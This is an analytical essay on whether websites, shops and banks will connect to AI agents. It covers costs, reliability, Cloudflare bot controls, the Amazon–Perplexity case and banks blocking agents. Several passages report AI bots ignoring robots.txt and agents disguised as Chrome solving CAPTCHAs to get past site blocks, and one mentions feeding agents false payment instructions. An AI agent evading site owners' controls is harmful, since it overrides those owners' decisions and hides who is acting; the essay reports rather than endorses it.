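Chang and colleagues also expect agents everywhere, but they call clicking buttons made for people a temporary solution that is slow and prone to errors. The two positions are compatible, because agents can start by using existing pages, and a busy site can add tools built for agents once it has enough agent visitors to justify the expense.

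Test results give Mollick some support. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built an agent called MolmoWeb 2 that works from screenshots, as a person does, finding the search box, typing, and using the results to decide what to do next. Ai2 first trained it on recorded examples, then let it practise on real websites while another AI judged whether it had completed each task. Practice raised the largest version's success rate from 64.8% to 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live sites, according to HeadTopics' *ウェブサイトを人間のように見て操作するオープンなAIエージェント「MolmoWeb 2」が登場*.

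The same article puts MolmoWeb 2 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on complex browser tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so other agents can probably beat MolmoWeb 2's 75.3%. But anyone can now have that level of performance for free, because Ai2 published the model along with its training data and code. MolmoWeb 2 supports Herd's point about easily built agents much better than BabyAGI did. A site owner who reached an agreement with every large AI company would still get visits from agents that belong to none of them.

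At a success rate of 75.3%, an agent fails about one task in four. That may be tolerable when it is only reading. If it can't find a pharmacy's opening hours, it can try another page, and the user loses perhaps a minute. When the agent takes actions, the kind of failure matters a great deal. Booking the wrong day is worse than stopping at a confusing form, but both lower the overall success rate equally. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong, which is a central part of the argument that connection will be slow.

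Browser agents are therefore well suited to reading a wide range of websites. They can also act on those sites, but without the checks that a purpose-built tool can offer, and only if the site's owner hasn't found a way to block them.

### Cheaper models

The price of using a language model of a given ability has fallen very fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

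Suppose an assistant reads 50 product pages of 2,000 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in all, to answer one question. That would have cost $2 at the 2022 price, too much for a free service to spend on a simple shopping question. At the 2024 price it costs less than a cent. Falling prices make reading on this scale routine, and an agent can also afford to check the same pages again the next day.

Agents offset some of the saving from cheaper tokens. De Santana and Cortiz report that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chatbot, and a team of agents up to fifteen times as many. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the user switches from a chatbot to a team of agents, the bill can rise by half. Companies also tend to want the newest model for difficult work, and its price may not fall.

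When an agent takes actions, tokens are often a smaller part of the cost than mistakes. If an agent books nonrefundable $400 tickets and gets one in every hundred wrong, mistakes cost an average of $4 per booking. Cheaper tokens wouldn't reduce that figure, but progress in AI still could, by making models more accurate.

Investors are already funding services that help agents read the internet. According to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet*, four startups raised that amount between them, and one of them, Exa, runs a search service for agents that handles 2 billion requests a month. Linq builds communication tools, while the other three mostly help agents find and collect information. The funding is evidence of what investors expect, which is weaker than evidence of what people will use, but Exa's request volume shows real demand.

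### Losing the customer

Nadella's main argument at DealBook was that if one platform won't accept agents, another will. Asked about Amazon, which had blocked Meta's Muse in September, he said that if Amazon didn't do it, "Shop" would. Most reports took this to mean Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, though *अमेजन बनाम मेटा* (Amar Ujala, 2026) notes that he didn't make it clear. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify had welcomed Muse.

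Nadella isn't neutral in that contest, because Microsoft stands to gain if shoppers leave Amazon for shops that accept agents. In April Microsoft said it would add Shopify's catalogue to Copilot Checkout, its AI shopping service, and make more than half a million merchants available there, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026). Microsoft also backed the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that Google developed with Shopify and others.

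The argument from competition can still be right. A shop that refuses agents loses a sale when a customer's agent finds a good substitute elsewhere and the customer doesn't come back in person. The size of the loss depends on how many customers use agents. If half of those customers buy elsewhere, the shop loses 1% of its customers when 2% use agents, and 20% when 40% do. Competitive pressure should therefore be strongest once agents are already common, which makes it a better reason to expect that nearly everything will be connected eventually than that it will be connected soon.

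Amazon can wait longer than most companies to let in outside shopping agents because it has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. The assistant had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*), though that is Amazon's own count and presumably includes people who tried it once. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, calls outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient".

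Amazon's store is already connected to an AI assistant that Amazon controls, Alexa for Shopping, which compares products, tracks prices and can automate some routine purchases. Competition may well push every large shop to connect to a model it controls, while leaving it free to keep out other companies' models.

*Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that by late November the two companies were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search among the main issues. The talks could be a result of the pressure Nadella described, but they fit just as well with a strong seller using a block to get better terms. Figures on how many Muse users bought elsewhere would help to decide between these explanations.

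Sellers also have a reason to hope that none of their rivals accepts agents. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, expects most business software to end up running behind agents, out of the user's sight. He says this will leave many apps with less pricing power and less loyal customers (Bishop, 2026, *Agents are very harsh customers*). If he's right, software companies as a group would be better off refusing agents, but each would gain by accepting them before its competitors did. Groups in that position often fail to cooperate, which supports Nadella's view, but a dominant seller can refuse agents without needing its rivals to do the same.

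Unlike browser agents and falling prices, competition gives websites more reason to let agents act than to let them read. A shop that lets an agent buy something gets the sale, but a news site that lets an agent read an article may get nothing, because the reader never sees the advertisements. The news site is therefore under less pressure to open up when a rival does.

### The personal agents of 2026

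The personal agents that went on sale or into testing in the autumn combine several of these mechanisms. Muse has a virtual computer with its own browser, so it can use sites that have no arrangement with Meta. It can also search Shopify's product catalogue directly, and Meta plans to add payment through Shop Pay and PayPal, according to Amar Ujala.

OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise connectors, with thousands of apps available for Dots and Duet. Google has an advantage with Gemini Spark because it runs Gmail and Google Calendar, so it can connect an agent to a great many people's mail and appointments without another company's consent.

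Once a user has linked an account, these agents can usually read it without asking again, but they can pay only with the user's approval or, in the case of Dots, under a rule the user has set. Meta says Muse also shows the user a record of what it has done.

The need for approval limits how much agents can do, even if models get cheaper. An agent that checks ten accounts every three hours makes 80 checks a day, and its user doesn't have to notice any of them. If the agent asked for approval 80 times a day, reviewing the requests would take as much time as a part-time job. More computing power lets agents read more, but they can take more actions only as fast as people are willing to approve them or to let agents act without asking.

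In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent books a flight to New York on its own. Muse and Duet would both stop before paying, but a Dot might go ahead if its user had set a rule that allowed it. Whether many people will set such rules probably depends on who pays for the mistakes. According to PYMNTS, Wells Fargo has already made its customers responsible for agents that act on their behalf, so those customers have a good reason to keep approving each payment themselves.

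## The case that connection will be slow and shallow

Wells Fargo has made customers responsible for their agents, which is an obstacle that a better model doesn't remove. People who expect connection to be slow think obstacles like this will determine how fast it happens, and that a model can be ready years before companies and their contracts are.

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents, and his regular co-author, Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity did, though they put it on the scale of the industrial revolution.

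### From invention to diffusion

Historians of technology distinguish between invention, the development of products, and diffusion, the gradual process by which people adopt those products. In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages for AI: models improve, companies build products on them, early users try the products, and organisations rearrange their work. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it hasn't really started even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents unusually fast.

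His main example is how factories adopted electricity. A steam engine once drove every machine in the building through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing it with an electric one, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could power each machine wherever it stood, so they could lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

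Similarly, an agent that clicks through a dentist's booking page does what the patient would have done, and the practice runs as before. Patients' agents might bring a bigger gain if they could trade slots overnight whenever someone cancelled. But even with a new model, the practice would need new rules on cancellation fees, and its staff would have to trust a diary they hadn't filled in.

In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) list several "speed limits" that delay a new ability's economic effect, including product development, changes to workflows and regulation. These should slow adoption most where mistakes do serious damage, so the most consequential uses should spread last. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal that argues they understate AI's impact, says they make good points about slow diffusion in safety-critical fields.

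Narayanan also thinks an agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. The personal agents of 2026 fit this rule fairly well, since they mostly stop for approval before paying.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't revised their thesis in response to this year's progress. Narayanan's keynote defends it "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems that build better successors. He thinks AI's economic potential already exists and the remaining obstacles lie outside the lab. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggested that readers who came round to the thesis after a disappointing model, GPT-5, might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, one impressive model shouldn't count against the thesis.

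This makes the thesis hard to test, because no single year of data can refute a claim that the decisive stage takes decades and hasn't begun. But the thesis also implies that large gains in what models can do should produce much smaller gains in what organisations finally deliver, and researchers can already measure that.

The argument is also mainly about organisations, but people can adopt a personal agent on their own. Muse is free for most uses to adults in the United States and Canada, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*, and they can start using it without asking an IT department. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar exception for attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. The argument for slow adoption is therefore stronger for hospitals and banks than for people booking restaurants.

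### Fifty steps at 98%

According to Narayanan, reliability is the concern people cite most often for not using AI more. It matters so much for agents because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them. If one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing a 50-step task is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right, making a tenth as many errors.

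One reply is that agents can notice and repair their errors. An agent that picks the wrong date can see it on the next page and go back. If it repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it finishes the 50-step task about 90% of the time, even if its accuracy per step doesn't improve.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Finishes 50 steps | Finishes 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
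| None | 36% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Agents clearly repair many of their mistakes. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Even if each step had taken 100,000 tokens, the job would have needed 26,000 steps, and an agent that got 98% of them right and repaired nothing would have had essentially no chance of succeeding.

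Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticised the claim on several grounds. The project's "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google had built software to restart agents that got stuck, so the model didn't do all the repairing. Google also released neither the code nor the logs, so it is hard to rule out copying from the many student operating systems online. But they accept that the project adds to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

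That is good evidence for repair and weaker evidence for reliability. Researchers often report the length of task that an agent finishes half the time. If errors that ruin the task occur at a constant rate, the tasks it finishes 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long. An agent that finishes half of its ten-hour tasks would then finish 99% of its tasks only when they take about nine minutes. Real error rates aren't constant, so this ratio is rough. But someone handing over a bank login cares much more about the length an agent can manage 99% of the time than the length it can manage half the time.

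An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. Code that doesn't run usually produces an error message, but a booking for the wrong date produces the same kind of confirmation page as a booking for the right one. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone by the time the agent notices them.

Narayanan's team tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, using ten to twelve metrics. These covered whether an agent performs the same way each time, copes with small changes in its environment, can tell afterwards whether it succeeded, and fails in ways that people can undo. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

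Consistency, the first of those properties, also affects the arithmetic above. An agent that scores 70% might always complete the same seven tasks out of ten, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm can give the first kind of agent those seven tasks without checking its work, but it has to check everything the second kind does. The 36% figure applies to unpredictable errors like the second agent's. If an agent's errors all come from one type of form, it will work well on sites without that form.

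### Agents on real websites

David Kaufman, founder of Siteline, ran a Claude agent 534 times on the websites of 100 business software products to find each product's monthly prices and main features. About 30% of the runs hit at least one error while searching or fetching pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns*. Most retries succeeded, but 5% ended with the agent leaving the company's site for other sources.

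A typical run made only three searches or page requests, so very roughly one request in nine failed. At that rate, an agent that didn't retry would almost never complete 50 requests in a row.

But when the agent retried, it often relied on third-party sites, which supplied 58% of its content in runs with access errors, compared with 12% in runs without them. When it couldn't open the pricing page of Braze, a marketing software company, it took the prices from two other websites, where they may have been out of date. The agent still finished the task, so its user might never have known that anything had gone wrong.

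Siteline sells tools for making websites easier for agents to use, so it benefits from finding that many are hard to use. The test also covered only reading, which should be the easy part.

Buying seems to be harder. Decodo, another vendor, scored a range of agent tools using their documentation and practical tests. Transactions averaged 0.43 out of 2, the lowest of any category, according to IT Brief UK. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reports that agents often reached the checkout but couldn't complete the purchase.

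Six tools got full marks for transactions, including ChatGPT Desktop and Amazon Nova Act. The average score was low, so these six were at most about a fifth of the tools tested. The market as a whole did poorly, but a shopper needs only one tool that works and probably already has the best-known one.

Poorly labelled websites are one obstacle. *The Text-Only Version Of Your Website Strips Out The Wrong Layer* (Manic, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of the top million home pages by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation. The survey found form fields with no label in the code on 51% of pages and buttons with no name on 30.6%. An agent that reads the code can't easily tell unnamed buttons apart. Errors per page rose about 10% in a year, so sites are not fixing their code in preparation for agents.

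Agents that work from screenshots, like MolmoWeb 2, depend less on labels, and better models may be able to handle unlabelled pages without any help from site owners. That would help, because site owners often still don't provide these labels, even though blind people who use screen readers have needed them for decades.

### Inside large firms

McKinsey's yearly survey gives the broadest view of how organisations use agents. It drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said their firm was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22%.

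A rise of 13 points a year is not slow, and if it continued, about four in five large firms would be scaling agents by 2029. But a firm counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one function, such as IT or marketing. Across firms of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any one function, and in manufacturing only 3% were. Together, the figures suggest that a firm scaling agents does so in roughly three of the eleven functions McKinsey asked about. McKinsey also didn't ask whether the agents use the internet, and an agent that sorts internal IT tickets may never connect to anything outside the company's network.

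Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their firm's operating earnings, about the same as the year before. This figure covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, so it doesn't show that agents in particular have failed to contribute to earnings.

McKinsey's survey does fit the story of factories and electricity. Among the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains from AI, nearly three-quarters said their firms had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may have caused the gains, as it did with electricity, but well-run firms may simply be better at both redesigning work and gaining from AI. McKinsey earns money by helping companies reorganise, so it has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

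The same survey found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but such self-reports may be wrong. In a trial by the research organisation METR, which Quartz (2026) describes, software developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR later found signs of a speedup with newer tools but considered this evidence unreliable.

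### More code, slightly more software

Software is the best place to check whether gains on single tasks reach the final product, because programmers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with colleagues who might have been using AI privately.

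Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install). Agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them.

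Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. To see how strong that limit is, take one stage of production in which code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight. Output is then

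(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. The paper's own model chains several such stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, use this study as evidence for what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up the middle layer, which is coding, but people still decide what to build and answer for the result. They think most knowledge work has the same structure. Software has few regulatory barriers, so they expect other professions to change more slowly.

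The 30% figure should be treated with caution. Code written this month may reach users much later, and agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, as Quartz notes, so part of the gap could be delay. The study by Demirer and colleagues also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, so some of the missing output may be running inside those companies. This omission could matter a lot, since 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

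The early stages of diffusion can take months rather than decades. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes coding agents as having moved "very quickly" into practice in the first half of 2025. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which places the decades in the final stage, when organisations reorganise.

Some tasks need less human deciding and checking than others. Moving a dental appointment involves little deciding, and the patient can check the result by reading one line. Agents could take over such errands almost completely. Filing a tax return or choosing a mortgage is harder to hand over, because the person remains responsible for a result that is hard to check.

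### Wide connection and deep connection

"Slow and shallow" combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that few services will be connected to language models, and the other is that many will be connected but little will depend on the connection. Connection is wide if agents can reach many services. It is deep if people rely on agents to act there, so that something important would go wrong if the agents failed for a week.

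Browser agents don't need site owners to build anything, so the claim that few services will be connected already looks wrong. Platforms can also connect many sites at once. Manic reports that Shopify switched on agent tools in August 2026 for every store using its standard page templates. Search Engine Journal's *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default* describes an audit of 122 leading Shopify stores, 89 of which returned a list of tools when an agent requested one.

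Few websites offer tools that language models can use. A census of 50,000 domains, self-published on veda.ng, found that fewer than 2 in 100 had a working MCP server in September 2026. But this share can change very quickly when one company controls the software behind many sites, so it's a poor basis for predicting that connection will stay narrow.

The evidence for shallowness is much better. Of those 122 Shopify stores, 89 published a file of instructions for agents, but only five merchants had written their own. Almost all the others had nearly identical copies of Shopify's template. An agent could use the checkout, but when it asked about the return window it got no answer, even though the store's policy page contained one. Most of these merchants probably don't know that their shop accepts agents, and few can be depending on agents for sales.

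Llms.txt files, which summarise a site for AI systems, seem to get even less use. The census cites server logs from 137,000 domains, where 97% of published llms.txt files received no requests. Agents still send only about 2% of their requests to checkout and payment pages, and most firms see no effect of AI on earnings. This evidence is consistent with connection spreading quickly across the web but deepening slowly.

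Software development is the main exception, because connection there has been both deep and fast. A company that builds a program with coding agents instead of buying one will find that decision expensive to reverse, and it may need the same agents to maintain the code. Nearly a third of the organisations in McKinsey's survey have done this at least once, within about a year of the tools becoming widely available.

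For individuals, connection could deepen faster than the factory comparison suggests. Electrifying a factory meant rebuilding it, but someone whose personal agent is already linked to a mailbox and a payment card can let it act alone by changing a setting. Firms have to deal with contracts and regulators first. The main obstacle for individuals is distrust of the agent, which a few months without a bad mistake might overcome.

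## The case that site owners will decide who gets in

Some people expect site owners to limit how much of the internet is connected to language models, because a bank or a shop can refuse even an agent that works perfectly. On this view, models will soon be able to use almost any website, but the owners of the valuable ones will choose which models to admit and on what terms. This differs from the argument about slow diffusion because the obstacle is a conflict of interest, which better models or more time may not remove.

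### What a visit used to pay for

For about 30 years, most sites let search engines copy their pages for free because the search engines sent them readers. Those readers saw advertisements or bought subscriptions, which paid for the pages. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's announcement of its new controls, Lee and Becker argue that AI companies have broken this bargain by taking content and sending almost no readers in return.

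Suppose a recipe site earns 2 cents in advertising each time someone opens a page. If 1,000 people open its lentil soup recipe, it earns $20. If an assistant reads the recipe and passes it on to those 1,000 people instead, the site earns nothing, although its recipe was just as useful to them.

Search engines now do something similar on their own results pages. Pew Research Center found that users clicked a normal result in 8% of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one, according to Enrique Dans in a post on The Good Men Project. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because they may appear more often for simple questions, where people would have been less likely to click anyway.

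Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. The 40% figure describes the worst cases, and it doesn't prove that crawling caused the fall. They also say that Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic, so publishers depend heavily on one company that increasingly answers questions itself.

AI companies send sites very few readers for the pages they crawl. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic crawled 988 pages for every visitor it referred, and Perplexity crawled 1,083, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). At 2 cents a visit, the recipe site would earn about two thousandths of a cent for each page Anthropic read. But the ratio is unstable. In the four weeks to 22 June, Anthropic crawled about 4,580 pages per referred visitor.

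### Asking, blocking and locking

The mildest way to refuse a bot is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the bots it doesn't want and the pages they should leave alone. It works only if the bot's operator chooses to obey it.

TollBit found that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier (*State of the AI Bots*, 2025). In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified reached pages that European sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. These figures don't show a trend, because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of fetchers.

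TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, but the AI companies disagree about whether the file covers live fetches. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google say it might not, because a person asked for the page. Anthropic says all its bots obey the file. OpenAI's position has some logic, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt when someone types in an address. But the person using that browser would see the site's advertisements, unlike someone reading a chatbot's answer.

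Most site owners haven't refused anyone. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 11,100 sites and found that 8.4% disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 4.3% disallowed ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages live. Zyte sells web scraping, so it benefits if the web looks open. But SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) also found that only a minority disallowed GPTBot in a separate October scan, 546 of 4,261 robots.txt files, or about 13%.

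Network blocking is stronger because the site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare in front of it, refuses to send the page. It blocks requests based on their network address, the browser's technical details and the pattern of visits. In September 2026, 23.8% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network got the error code for a deliberate refusal, according to SEOmator.

Filtering works well against a crawler that requests thousands of pages from known addresses, but much less well against an agent in someone's browser. TollBit warned in 2025 that AI browsers appear in a site's logs as Chrome, load the advertisements and solve CAPTCHAs. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also turn away more people. Filters can also be erratic, and in a test by The Verge, which HotNews.ro describes, a shop's security system blocked Muse shortly after letting it in.

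A log-in wall shows pages only to people with accounts, so the site can limit how much each account reads and close accounts that break its terms. It keeps out crawlers without accounts, but also casual readers. It does little against a personal agent, because the agent can log in with the password its user gave it.

### Charging for access

Licences let a site sell access to AI companies instead of refusing it. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The review site Yelp now requires agents to have a licence to use its data, according to Dans. Unlike robots.txt, a licence lets a publisher sue a company that breaks it, but it binds only the company that signed it. Weiss and colleagues concede that the deals are still mostly negotiated one by one and are unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost. The owner of a small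 food blog probably won't get a deal.

Payment per request is meant to let smaller sites charge for access too. When a bot asks for a page, the server replies with a price, and the bot gets the page only if its operator has agreed to pay. Cloudflare offered this as "pay per crawl" in 2025. According to PPC Land, by July 2026 Cloudflare was moving towards paying publishers when an AI company used their content in an answer.

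The change to payment per answer makes sense because one crawl can supply thousands of answers or none, so a fair price per crawl is hard to set. But publishers can count crawls in their own logs, while they can't see the answers an AI company gives its users, so they would have to trust somebody else's count. Cloudflare has also announced a tool that lets customers charge chosen visitors, human or bot, for pages, datasets and tools, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

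Licences and payments both depend on blocking, because an AI company has little reason to pay for a page its bot can take for free, unless it fears a lawsuit. TollBit reported that AI bots' visits to its paywall rose about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but that figure counts all the bots that sites sent to the paywall, whether or not they paid.

### Signed identities

Sites can't offer different terms to different agents unless they know whose agent is visiting. A bot normally gives its name in a line of text in the request, and any other program can copy that line. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the name with a signature that is very hard to forge:

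1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. Its software uses the private key to sign each request, including the name of the site and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the private key. An impostor who copies the signature can't use it on another site or after it expires.

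The signature identifies the company operating the agent, but not the user or what the user approved. Signing is also voluntary, and an agent that signs its requests is easier to block. If sites mostly use signatures to refuse agents, operators that hide their agents will get in more often than those that sign. This may be why about half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network were still unsigned in November. However, Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

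Cloudflare wants to reward bot operators that identify themselves truthfully and don't abuse their access. They can become "Verified", which lets them visit sites that admit their kind of bot. An operator that cheats loses that status across more than 20% of web domains. Lee and Becker acknowledge that many agents run on platforms built by someone else, so a site may trust the platform without trusting the person using it. They propose passing the operator's name along with each request, but admit that this kind of trust might not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

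### Cloudflare's September defaults

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced new default settings, to take effect on 15 September, for domains joining its network from that date.

| Class of bot | What it includes | Default on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Crawlers that index pages to answer later questions | Allowed |
| Agent | Live fetches and browser agents | Blocked on pages with advertisements |
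| Training | Crawlers that collect pages to train models, including those that also index for search | Blocked on pages with advertisements |

Every customer, including those on the free plan, can change these settings. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, they can block each class of bot everywhere, block it only on pages with advertisements, or allow it. Cloudflare's software detects which pages carry advertisements. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

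A second rule, from the same date, applies to existing customers who have chosen to block Training or turned on the older "Block AI bots" setting. For them, Cloudflare also blocks crawlers that combine training with search, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft's Bing. Customers could opt out before that date.

Cloudflare's announcement and documentation mention the defaults only for new domains, but two web agencies describe them more broadly. Blaze Commerce says they also cover existing sites on the free plan, and Magnet's *Split Training From Search Before Sept 15* says they cover free accounts whose owners never changed the setting.

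Together, the two rules seem to hurt new sites that depend on advertising. Search is allowed, but Google's main crawler counts as both Search and Training, and Cloudflare says the new defaults affect crawlers that do both. An owner who leaves the settings alone could therefore block Google from the pages that need visitors. Cloudflare hopes the rule will push companies to run separate crawlers for each purpose. But Google has the stronger position, because many owners would probably rather unblock it than lose most of their referrals.

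Most online shops carry no advertisements, as Blaze Commerce points out, so the defaults hardly affect them. The defaults protect pages that earn money from attention, while shops and banks make their own decisions about agents.

### Amazon and other companies' agents

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested whether a site owner can use the law to keep an agent off its site. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

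Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity then resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as ordinary Chrome. Perplexity replied that Amazon really objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

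In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminally liable, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

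The case continues because the appeal concerned only the temporary ban. Amazon amended its complaint, and at a hearing in November the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about conduct by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

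The August ruling may not protect every agent. Muse works in a browser on Meta's cloud computers, so Meta's machines do contact the shop directly. A court could still decide that the user, rather than Meta, is accessing the site, but it couldn't rely on the same facts.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. On 20 September Amazon blocked Muse, after asking Meta to exclude its store (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and could see customers' account pages and order histories. Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying line in their requests (SC Media, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*). Meta's earlier assurance that Muse uses passwords without seeing them doesn't address the objection about order histories.

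Amazon could still sue over its terms of use. But the warning it shows Muse's users, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, refers to conditions that Amazon's customers accepted, so the clearest breach is by those customers, whom Amazon has little reason to sue.

Amazon also sends its own agent, Buy for Me, to other companies' shops. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is more open than Muse's approach. But brands are included unless they object, while Amazon complained that Meta had not asked its permission first.

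### The banks

In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab each said it doesn't let outside agents log in as the customer and act in the account, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Morgan Stanley also began blocking agents, although it said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Bank of America is working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

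Under its terms from 24 November, Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk and can end an agent's access at any time. Press reports often list the bank with the others, but its policy is different.

On security, banks argue that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's records don't show whether the customer or the agent acted. Criminals could also pose as a well-known agent or feed a real one false payment instructions. Executives also worry that the law is unclear on whether a customer has authorised a payment that an agent chose to make.

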